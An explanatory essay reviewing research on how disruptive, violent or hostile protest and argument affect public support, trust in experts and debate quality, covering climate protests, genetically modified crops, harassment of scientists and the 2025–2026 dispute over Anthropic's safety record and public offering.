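*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the reduction. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

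### Just Stop Oil on the M25

In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The group wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests.

People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. Public support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) later reported the surveys in a journal.

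Most of that rise probably had another cause. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. That would account for only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support. The COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight and may explain much of the rest. It could also have raised both awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil would then have gone with more support for climate policies too, which it didn't.

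Opinion about climate policies may have split slightly. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil were more supportive of these policies if they already identified with Friends of the Earth, and tended to be less supportive if they didn't. When Social Change Lab looked only at changes over the fortnight, this pattern was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

The surveys cover two weeks of a three-year campaign, while Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) looked at all of it in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group, but worry about climate change stayed high throughout. Newspapers wrote more about oil and gas licences when they wrote more about Just Stop Oil, though few readers seem to have connected the two. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of respondents had heard of the group,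 but only 17 out of 250 could say roughly what it wanted.

Public opinion swung against a ban on new licences in the summer of 2023 and had swung back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the first swing to the Conservative government, since Conservative voters moved most. They conclude that Just Stop Oil was neither effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion on the issue. But the government was using the group in its argument, with the energy secretary calling the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil". If that helped persuade Conservative voters, the group's unpopularity did some indirect damage that their conclusion doesn't account for.

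Disliking the activists also made people more willing to see them imprisoned. Only 29% of people in one survey favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest in general, but a majority in another welcomed the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists, five of whom had received between four and five years.

Press coverage didn't depend on tactics alone. The *Daily Mail* used words such as "zealots", "clowns" or "idiot" in 31% of its print articles about Just Stop Oil, but during the same period it wrote warmly about people who sawed down traffic cameras to protest against a charge on polluting cars. Campaigners who picket Firm A will therefore get different coverage from newspapers that like its product than from those that don't.

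### Why the studies disagree

In two other experiments, illegal or extreme protests reduced support for the activists but not for their cause. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a large representative sample of Americans supported climate activists less when the activists broke the law than when they marched legally, but were no less supportive of ending new oil and gas drilling. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protests increased concern about climate change compared with moderate ones, but reduced support for the activists.

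In experiments by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt, described in the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), people who read about a disruptive protest were more likely to name climate change as an important issue. But those who read about activists blocking a Danish road to oppose new motorways became more supportive of new motorways.

Vandeweerdt reports preliminary results from a broader test in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article on disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as a top problem, and support for three environmental policies rose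 by 3% from a baseline of 47%. But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from a baseline of 54%.

| Study | Compared with | The protesters | A moderate group | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Milder protest | Less support | – | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Milder protest | Less support | More support | No change |
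| *Out of the labs and into the streets* | Legal march | Less support | – | No change in policy support |
| Anthropocene Magazine | Milder protest | Less support | – | More concern |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Control group | Less support | No change | Less policy support |
| University of Copenhagen | No article | – | – | More attention, less support for the specific demand |
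| Vandeweerdt | No article | – | – | More attention, more policy support |

Every study in the table that measured support for the protesters found that extreme tactics reduced it. This is compatible with a radical flank effect, in which a more moderate group gains support by comparison with the group that blocks the road. Campaigners can benefit from this effect only if the public sees the moderates as separate from the protesters who use extreme tactics.

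The results on support for the cause conflict. Simpson and colleagues always gave participants a peaceful group to approve of, which may have made it easier to reject the vandals and still support the cause. Vandeweerdt's two results may differ because the Danish question was about what the activists had demanded, while the British questions were about environmental policy more broadly.

Familiarity may matter too. Mayrhofer and colleagues observe that the negative results come largely from laboratory experiments with fictional groups, while studies of real groups more often find neutral or positive effects. They suggest that experiments capture people's initial annoyance, which may fade as they get used to the protests. This may apply to Just Stop Oil, which British readers had been hearing about for years.

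Their own study tracked German news coverage over time, using a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked roads. When newspapers had published ten more articles about Last Generation in the past month, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future were 7% higher at left-leaning outlets and 5% lower at right-leaning ones, so the blockades seem to have helped the more moderate group only with left-leaning readers. These effects didn't last. In the long run, support for Fridays for Future among left-leaning commenters grew more slowly with heavy coverage of Last Generation than with coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

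People who comment on news sites are unusually opinionated, and other events could have influenced both the coverage and the comments. But a split like this would explain why some national averages hardly change.

### Violence and votes

Violence may lead onlookers to care more about order than about the protesters' grievance. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s and early 1970s found this in news coverage and voting. According to R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires*, the Democratic vote share rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent civil rights protests. When protesters started violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about "social control". *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* recounts that Wasow linked violent protests to a shift among white voters towards the Republicans that tipped an election.

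Support for Spain's 15-M protest movement also fell, from 65% to 53%, when its protests turned violent. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that the Green Party received fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage.

But officials can respond to violence even when voters punish it. Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, showed protest scenarios to American citizens, members of civic organisations and public officials. Violent protests attracted disapproval but also made people more responsive on policy. Among nonviolent protests, only those by Black protesters made people more responsive, even though people approved of them less than of those by white protesters. Dasch and colleagues also cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which predicted that conservatives would support the protesters' main policy goals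 more if there had been both peaceful and violent protests nearby.

Wasow's result is therefore a poor basis for a general law. It concerns events in one country more than fifty years ago, and a riot may have a different effect when most people have already seen a video of what caused it. Researchers also can't assign riots to cities at random, so they have to separate the effect of the violence from the effect of whatever provoked it. *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) describes the evidence as inconclusive. Some activists accept that riots damage their reputation but think they are necessary to get any attention.

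### Disruption, hostility and violence

The term "extreme protest" covers actions that have little in common. A person who lies silently in the road may hold no grudge against the drivers. Campaigners can also call a named scientist a murderer in a polite-looking leaflet. Researchers have often grouped such actions together, so their results are hard to apply to the campaigners' plan to denounce Firm A's managers and picket their homes.

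| Study | What the extreme protesters did | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Blocked traffic, threw blood over trucks, advocated violence | Disruption, property damage and hostility to people |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Damaged company property, threw stones at employees' cars | Property damage and violence |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | Harassed people who ignored a petition, injured a guard | Hostility to people and violence |
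| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Occupied an office, blocked transport or damaged infrastructure | Disruption and property damage, tested separately |
| Social Change Lab | Blocked a motorway | Disruption only |

The best evidence on hostile words comes from one of the experiments by Feinberg and colleagues. According to Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma*, participants read a news article about a Black Lives Matter march. In one version, the marchers chanted about frying police officers like bacon. The movement won more support when the researchers removed the chant, so the chant was enough to reduce support without blocked roads or broken windows. But the chant suggests killing people, so it is much harsher than "liar" and somewhat harsher than "poisoner".

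If the campaigners picket the research director's home, onlookers will therefore probably think less of them. It is much less certain that they will also think less of independent tests. A separate group that had asked politely for the tests might even gain a little support, but Firm A would have a strong incentive to tell reporters that the two groups were the same.

The campaigners could get attention in a way that is less likely to distract from their demand. If they block the loading dock where Firm A ships its product, a reporter who asks why they are there will hear that the firm's own tests lasted only six weeks. If they protest outside the director's house, the reporter is more likely to write about her children.

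## What hostile argument does to debates about contested technologies

A hostile campaign could drive away half of Firm A's customers and still leave everyone worse informed about whether its product is safe. That would hurt the campaigners too, because independent tests are of little use to them if nobody believes the laboratory.

Researchers can't measure the quality of a debate directly, but they can measure four things that matter to it:

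- **Accuracy.** Do people's beliefs about the risk move towards the evidence?
- **Openness.** Are people willing to hear the other side?
- **Trust in competent sources.** Do people trust those who know the subject more than those who don't?
- **Participation.** Who stays in the discussion, and who gives up?

Most experiments measure trust, because it is easy to ask readers what they think of a scientist. Accuracy is much harder to measure for a new technology because nobody yet knows how risky it is, which is partly why people are arguing about it.

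### Rude comments about nanotechnology

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The "Nasty Effect"*, tested whether rudeness affects people who read an online discussion without joining in. A representative sample of Americans read a balanced blog post about nanotechnology, the manipulation of materials at the smallest scales, followed by reader comments that were either civil or rude. The content of the comments was consistent, according to Scientific American's *Academic tone-trolling*. Participants then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the benefits far outweigh the risks) to 5 (the risks far outweigh the benefits).

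Rude comments had no significant effect on readers as a whole. But they pushed supporters and sceptics of the technology further apart, and made highly religious readers slightly more worried. A blog post called *Polarizing comments*, whose author read the averages off the paper's graphs, gives these figures:

| Readers | After civil comments | After rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics of nanotechnology | 3.25 | 3.50 |
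| Supporters of nanotechnology | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Highly religious | 3.14 | 3.28 |

The gap between sceptics and supporters more than doubled, from 0.25 to 0.65 points, but neither group moved by more than a quarter of a point. Brossard said in a radio interview, WFDD's *Nasty Effect*, that the insults were "quite tame", along the lines of "idiot". Worse abuse might have a larger effect, or readers might find it easier to dismiss.

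People exaggerated the finding as they repeated it, which made the debate about incivility less accurate even without insults. *Polarizing comments* describes how two of the researchers wrote in the *New York Times* that rude comments left readers with a "much more polarized" understanding of the risks. *Popular Science* cited their article when it closed its comment sections in September 2013, and one podcast said that "Comments kill the Internet".

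Nanotechnology can also divide people without any rude comments. In another experiment, with 1,862 Americans, people who read balanced information about its risks and benefits split along cultural lines more than people who read nothing. Brossard says in *Trolls win* (2013), a university press release, that open disagreement in comments can sway readers even when it is polite. Anderson and colleagues gave everyone the same blog post, so their result isolates the effect of tone, but tone is probably a small part of why people disagree about new technologies.

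Later research suggests that readers hold rudeness against whoever allows it. In one experiment, people read the same uncivil comments below a news article, but thought the article less biased if the site appeared to moderate its comments. Masullo, Tenenboim and Lu (2021), in *Toxic atmosphere effect*, propose that uncivil comments can make a news outlet seem less credible. If so, a newspaper could lose readers' trust because Firm A's customers and the campaigners fought in its comments, even if its own report was fair.

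### Aggressive experts

Scientists get angry too, often with people who reject what they consider settled science. *Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles* (Yuan, 2017) compared a real blog post attacking opponents of genetically modified food with two milder rewrites. The titles described these opponents as "Misinformed Idiots" in the original, "Misinformed" in the neutral version, and "GMO Worriers" who had been misled in the polite one. Some of the 416 participants believed the writer was a food scientist with ten years' experience of the subject, and others believed he was just a father of three. They rated the post and its writer on a scale from 1 to 7.

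| Style | Quality of the post, if by a scientist | Quality of the post, if by a father | Likability of the writer (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 3.64 | 4.12 | 3.02 |
| Neutral | 5.02 | 4.78 | 4.56 |
| Polite | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.07 |

The neutral and polite posts did about equally well on quality, so most of the gain came from leaving out the insults. Being a scientist didn't protect the aggressive writer, perhaps because participants found aggression much more out of character in a scientist than in a father. They rated a polite father's post more than a point and a half higher than an aggressive scientist's. Readers who decide whom to believe by tone will sometimes trust a polite amateur over a rude but more competent expert.

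The study measured what people thought of the post and its writer, not whether they changed their minds about the food. Results are also less consistent for the perceived quality of the message than for the writer's likability. In *Does being a jerk work?*, Yuan, Besley and Lou (2018) found that an aggressive scientist was less likable but that aggression had "potentially positive effects" on how people judged the message. In two other experiments, with 229 and 268 people, an aggressive scientist writing about genetically modified organisms was rated worse on both likability and message quality. In one of them, a smile in the writer's photograph seemed to worsen the effect.

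Tone may matter more than a speaker's employer. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, showed people a scientific debate in which one speaker was a scientist or a lobbyist and spoke neutrally or aggressively. Participants trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist but found his information just as credible. When the speaker was aggressive, they trusted him less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less. The aggression in such experiments can be slight. In a similar experiment about health, the neutral speaker complained of "methodological mistakes" and the aggressive one of "really dumb methodological mistakes".

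Hostile speakers may lose some credibility simply for departing from a neutral tone. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* reports that enthusiastic speakers lost credibility too.

People can also think less of experts without thinking less of their findings. Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues, in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, gave 222 trainee teachers a newspaper article about two experts who disagreed. Those who read an uncivil version rated the experts as less knowledgeable, honest and well-meaning than other readers did, but rated the research about as useful for the classroom. A toxicologist who calls Firm A's managers poisoners may therefore damage her reputation more than people's belief in her data. That would still hurt the campaigners if they needed her to explain the next set of results.

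### Attacks on motive

A critic can also question a scientist's motives calmly. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared the effect of doing this with that of criticising the evidence. In the study, 439 students and then 199 American adults read a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, each from a named researcher. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an extra sentence that attacked the research or the researcher, and participants rated how far they favoured each claim. The table gives the fall in support in standard deviations.

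| The extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The researcher made up data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The researcher made up data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The researcher had a financial interest in the result | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
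| Colleagues considered the researcher sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last two attacks had no significant effect, and the effects of the other four didn't differ significantly. So people reacted about as strongly to a consultancy as to a missing control group or invented data. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to persuade people more than an attack on the researcher alone.

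People can reasonably trust Dr. Martinez less if the maker of the foot powder has paid him for eight years. The tobacco companies gave people good reason to ask who pays for research. But a financial tie is usually weaker evidence against a study than a serious flaw in the study itself.

As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 studies are unsound. Critics can find a serious flaw in 60% of the unsound studies and 15% of the sound ones. If they search hard enough, they can also find a financial tie for 90% of the unsound studies and 75% of the sound ones.

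| What critics find | Unsound studies | Sound studies | Chance that the study is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious flaw | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| A financial tie | 180 | 600 | 23% |

A flaw raises the chance that a study is unsound from 20% to 50%, while a tie barely raises it. Readers who rejected every study with a tie would discard 600 sound studies to avoid 180 unsound ones. If critics invent ties, they can do so for any study, so the accusation doesn't help readers judge which studies are sound.

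An attack on motive can damage a debate when it persuades people whether or not it is true. It lowers belief in good and bad research alike, so people's beliefs get no more accurate. It is also easy to make, because anyone can ask who funded a study, while finding a missing control group takes some expertise. Once both sides notice that attacking motives works as well as criticizing methods, they have less reason to read each other's studies.

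*Contested science communication*, a 2025 study of newspaper articles and their comment sections, describes readers who portrayed a scientist negatively and gave that as the reason to reject the science. Barnes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of anti-vaccine websites claimed that medicine was full of conflicts of interest.

Readers can discount criticism from someone unqualified, however. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which someone disputed a scientist's claim. Participants trusted the scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the critic had no relevant expertise. Barnes and colleagues gave their participants no critic to assess. They presented the accusation as fact, sometimes with an official body behind it, so their results probably overstate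 the effect of a stranger's insinuation.

### The fight over genetically modified crops

Companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops widely in the mid-1990s. The European Union effectively froze new approvals from 1998 to 2004, and activists in several countries tore up field trials.

The activists had reasons to object even if GM food was safe to eat. They argued that pulling up trial crops prevents harm, because pollen and seeds spread, perhaps irreversibly, to neighbouring farms whose owners never agreed to the trial. In 2000 an English jury cleared 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage for cutting down a field of GM maize, after they defended themselves on these grounds. Critics also objected that patents gave a few companies control over seed, and that crops designed to survive a weedkiller would tie farmers to it. They accused regulators and university scientists of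 corporate capture, meaning that the industry controlled the people who were supposed to check it.

Some of these worries were well founded. Large British trials, published in 2003, found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, because of the weedkillers farmers used with the GM crops. The reverse was true of maize. Activists had damaged some of the trial sites, and if they had destroyed them all, they would have lost some of the best evidence for their own case.

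The attacks also hit public institutes, which the charge of corporate capture fitted less well:

| Trial | What happened |
|---|---|
| Colmar, France, 2010: vines altered to resist a virus | Activists uprooted them, although the institute had involved local residents and winegrowers in overseeing the trial |
| Rothamsted, England, 2012: wheat altered to repel aphids | The scientists publicly asked protesters to talk instead of destroying the crop. The trial went ahead under guard, and the wheat failed to repel aphids in the field |
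| Bicol, Philippines, 2013: "Golden Rice", altered to help prevent vitamin A deficiency | Protesters destroyed the plot, but trials at other sites continued |

Destroying trials risked leaving the research to the companies whose power the activists feared. At Rothamsted, security cost roughly three times as much as the research. A large company can pay for that or move its trials abroad, but a public institute usually can't. BASF, a German chemical company, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012 and blamed a lack of acceptance in Europe.

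Outcomes varied across Asia. India's regulator approved a GM aubergine, but the environment minister suspended it in 2010 after a series of heated public meetings. Bangladesh approved a similar aubergine three years later, and its farmers began to grow it. The Philippines approved Golden Rice in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

In China, researchers fed Golden Rice to schoolchildren without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified. Greenpeace drew attention to this in 2012, officials lost their jobs, and a journal later retracted the study. The accusation was harsh but largely correct, and people who became more suspicious of GM researchers afterwards were responding to evidence.

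Sixth Tone's *Chinese Scientists Are Speaking Out Online. Is Anyone Listening?* says that Chinese scientists have tried for more than a decade to convince the public that GM food is safe, and failed. It blames much of this failure on their reluctance to speak plainly. William Hallman told scientists at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015) that "the public is not irrational". A scientist who thinks the public is irrational is likely to write something like the "Misinformed Idiots" post.

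### What hostility caused, and what it didn't

Activists clearly caused the loss of the plots they destroyed and the cost of guarding the others. They probably also deterred some researchers from planning trials, though it is hard to say how many. Field trials in Europe became much rarer during the freeze on approvals, but companies then had little reason to test crops they couldn't sell.

Public distrust also had other sources. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of reassurance that beef was safe. GM food reached British shops at about the same time, with reassurances from some of the same officials. The first GM crops saved farmers work or money but gave shoppers little reason to accept even a small risk. Europeans might have rejected GM food even if activists had been polite.

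Attacks on the technology may still have made things worse. Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues say in *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions* that misinformed attacks on GM technology affect trust in the organisations that produce it, as does the worry that these organisations put profit before the public good. That worry is about structural conflict, so testimonials to the producers' kindness wouldn't address it. Landrum and colleagues recommend that producers commit to open research practices, which let outsiders check the work.

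The activists may also have got much of what they wanted, since European farmers still grow very few GM crops. Destroying trials may not have backfired if their aim was to keep the crops out, but it was a worse tactic for anyone who wanted to find out which crops were harmful.

### Harassment and silence

Harassment can make scientists stop taking part in a debate without changing anyone's mind. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. Fifteen percent had received death threats, and 22% threats of physical or sexual violence. Those who reported the most frequent attacks were also the most likely to say the experience had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 climate scientists, 39% of whom had experienced online abuse because of their work.

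Neither figure is a reliable estimate for scientists in general. The figures could be too high if people who have suffered abuse are more willing to answer a survey about it, or too low if scientists who have already withdrawn from public life are harder to reach. Scientists who say they will speak less may also not follow through.

The effect on onlookers is easier to test. In a preregistered experiment, 1,246 German internet users saw social media posts by two invented scientists, either alone or with abusive comments. The abuse included asking which "fake university" the scientist had attended and calling the scientist ugly. Average trust in the scientists was 3.39 out of 5 with the abuse and 3.65 without it. The fall was larger among people who already believed that academics ignore or deceive ordinary citizens.

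The abuse didn't reduce trust in scientists in general, or belief in one attacked scientist's claim that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition. Participants saw the claim only later, in a questionnaire, which may have weakened any effect. The experiment also compared abuse with no comments, so ordinary criticism might have lowered trust in the attacked scientists too. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, harassment damages debate more by silencing experts than by persuading their audience.

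When moderate people leave, everyone else gets a distorted picture of who disagrees with them. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* found that frequent commenters on Facebook have more polarised opinions than other people and use more toxic language. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people following the dispute over Firm A are mild and 100 are harsh. If 2% of the mild people and 30% of the harsh ones comment, 18 commenters are mild and 30 are harsh, so a tenth of the audience supplies almost two-thirds of the commenters. If abuse then drives away half of the mild commenters, the harsh share rises to 77% without anyone becoming angrier.

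Civility may draw people into debates as well as keep them there. In two British experiments with debates on Twitter, civil discussion increased trust and political engagement, especially among people with little interest in politics. The harm from uncivil discussion was less clear.

### When civility protects the powerful

Demands for politeness suit people who are already getting their way. Firm A's managers can mislead customers in courteous press releases, while a customer who has fallen ill will probably shout. If a newspaper prints only calm letters, it will hear more from the managers. Critics call it "tone-trolling" when someone objects to how a person argues in order to avoid addressing the argument. The experiments on aggressive experts don't settle this complaint, because they show that readers penalise people who break the norm of politeness but don't show that the norm is fair.

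Politeness can also hide a conflict of interest, because questions about money seem rude. The Collaborative for Health and Environment published a critical account of how food and chemical companies treated the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC), which had classified the weedkiller glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer in 2015. The account quotes an email in which a former Kraft Foods scientist wrote to a former Syngenta scientist, "We all need to gather somehow and expose IARC." Two former employees don't speak for an industry, but it took public records requests to get the email, and a strict rule against questioning motives would have discouraged those requests.

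The case of Kevin Folta, an American plant scientist who defends GM crops in public, supports both sides. When he was attacked, a friend writing for the New England Skeptical Society defended him by saying that he had no research funding from business. Emails released in 2015 then showed that Monsanto, which sold GM seed, had given his university $25,000 for his public outreach. The money wasn't for research, so the friend's statement could still be true, and the emails didn't suggest that he had falsified any science. But audiences at his talks could reasonably want to know about the donation. Folta also received threats, from which nobody learned anything about GM crops.

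The critics of civility are right that people must be able to ask about money, but they can ask without hostility. People turned against Dr. Martinez because of a plain statement that the company had paid him as a consultant. A ban on insults can forbid "corporate stooge" and still allow that statement. But it won't stop people from overreacting to a financial tie, because the participants in that experiment, if they overreacted at all, were reacting to polite statements.

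It also matters who enforces the rule. Firm A's managers might call "Firm A withheld the March results" uncivil because it embarrasses them. A moderator could ask whether a similar sentence about the campaigners would be acceptable. If "the campaign withheld its March accounts" would be allowed, the sentence about Firm A should be too.

The campaigners could ask everyone who gives evidence about the product to disclose their funding, including their own toxicologist, so that nobody has to treat the question as an accusation. They could also ask for details that are more informative than the existence of a tie, such as whether the sponsor could block publication. Suppose that 30% of unsound studies and 3% of sound ones had a contract that allowed this. Finding such a contract would raise the chance that a study is unsound from 20% to about 71%, whereas finding an unspecified financial tie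 would raise it to 23%.

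## The dispute over AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Like Firm A, the companies that build the most capable AI models are accused of rushing out something that could hurt people, and some of them agree that it could. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). It is building advanced AI anyway, in competition with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others.

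Much of the argument is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human help. Critics fear that people would lose control of the resulting systems.

### Accusations in every direction

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

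According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement, but the centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it only as joining the coalition. The centre itself accused Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

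These critics allege different degrees of fault. Racing towards a known danger is reckless if the risk is unjustifiable. Trading on a reputation for safety while quietly weakening the pledges behind it is closer to deception. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is self-deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That is a prediction, and it could be true even if the company's leaders had good intentions. The charges of deception and self-deception also conflict, because leaders who have convinced themselves that they are protecting humanity aren't lying when they say so.

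The companies defend their conduct by pointing to competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but that if careful people refuse to build AI, humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian governments get it first. On the day of the share sale, he said that an obsession with safety was in Anthropic's "DNA", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A company spokesperson defended Anthropic in general terms, telling Nolan that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

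Besides the critics who think Anthropic's caution is fake, others accuse it of faking its fears about AI. Amodei complains that the company's support for regulation has brought charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of regulatory capture in October 2025. Some of the industry's allies also describe AI safety advocacy in general as an influence campaign funded by rich donors.

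### What the companies' record reveals

Anthropic's leaders write essays about the danger, which shows that they know about it. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, the dispute is therefore mostly over whether the risk is justifiable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. When job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

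Both effects fit into one formula. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic didn't exist, s the share of that risk which its example removes, and k the factor by which its acceleration of the field multiplies the rest:

risk with Anthropic = R × (1 − s) × k

Suppose R is 10% and s is 30%. If k is 1.2, the risk falls to 8.4%, and Anthropic's existence is a good thing. If k is 1.6, the risk rises to 11.2%. The company does more harm than good if k is above about 1.43.

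These numbers are invented, and well-meaning people could disagree about the real ones. The race itself is therefore weak evidence of ill intent, especially since the signatories agree that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. But people who own part of a company worth about $1 trillion have a strong motive to believe that k is small, so Hendrycks's charge is harder to dismiss than a charge of lying. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped in February might have made this promise easier to check.

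Amodei proposes a rule that would also bind Anthropic's rivals, as one would expect from a company trapped by competition. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in each company, and would limit how quickly a company could use a new model to build the next. If the Center for AI Safety is right about the lobbying, the amendments that Anthropic's lobbyists asked for would be much better evidence of the company's intent than an essay, which is easy to write. The amendments would fit the essay if they fixed an unworkable clause, but not if they removed the penalties.

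*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop its successor, but that Anthropic itself will try only 14 days. This behavior fits a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would do far more if every company were bound to do the same, but it also fits a company that wants credit for caution without making the sacrifices it requires.

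The embedded evaluators could be more informative. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some and has given them access similar to an employee's. How much this counts in the company's favour depends on who chooses them and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

In February the company dropped its commitments to pause, and in the autumn it added commitments to the evaluators and the waiting period. A long series of revisions that all loosened the rules would be hard to attribute to honest rethinking. This series is short and mixed, and the abandoned pledge may matter more than the two new ones.

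Comparing private statements with public ones revealed a lot about the tobacco companies, but there are fewer private statements to compare here. The signatories' statement cites no internal documents. It contrasts Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI with its race to build it. The Center for AI Safety also contrasts the warnings with the company's pitch to investors, but that pitch is public too. A company can't easily hide a danger it describes in a prospectus, though it can mislead people about how carefully it handles the danger. Knowing what Anthropic's safety staff told its managers before the February change would help settle whether the company did that. The closest evidence in Nolan's reporting comes from three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Growth past 5,000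 employees could cause that without anyone intending it.

Some smaller disputes offer clearer evidence of deceit. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, reported an accident to Californian regulators but left out key details about its car dragging a pedestrian. The full severity emerged only after outside scrutiny. The omission is better evidence of motive than essays are, because it concerned one specific event, favoured the company and would have been easy to avoid. An honest company would probably have mentioned the dragging.

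### What the critics' record reveals

The same tests apply to the people making the accusations. Signatories of the November statement include AI safety researchers, open-source advocates and "accelerationists", who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. A single hidden aim could not easily explain why such a mixed group signed. Some have interests at stake, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs an AI company of his own, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. But many others have no obvious commercial reason to sign. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who sign the same text have not each investigated the company.

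Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety in September, two months before the share sale. Someone who didn't believe in the danger would have had little reason to give up the job, so the resignation is good evidence that Coxon is sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since colleagues who knew as much as he did chose to stay.

Critics who say that donors pay for safety advocacy are often right, but this rarely reveals much, because full-time advocates need salaries whether or not they are sincere. Evidence that a donor had dictated or blocked a position would be more informative. In 2025 OpenAI, which was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, subpoenaed nonprofit groups that had criticised it, partly to find out whether Musk was funding them. The question was fair, but responding to a subpoena takes time and legal fees, so even a small group with nothing to hide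 might speak out less.

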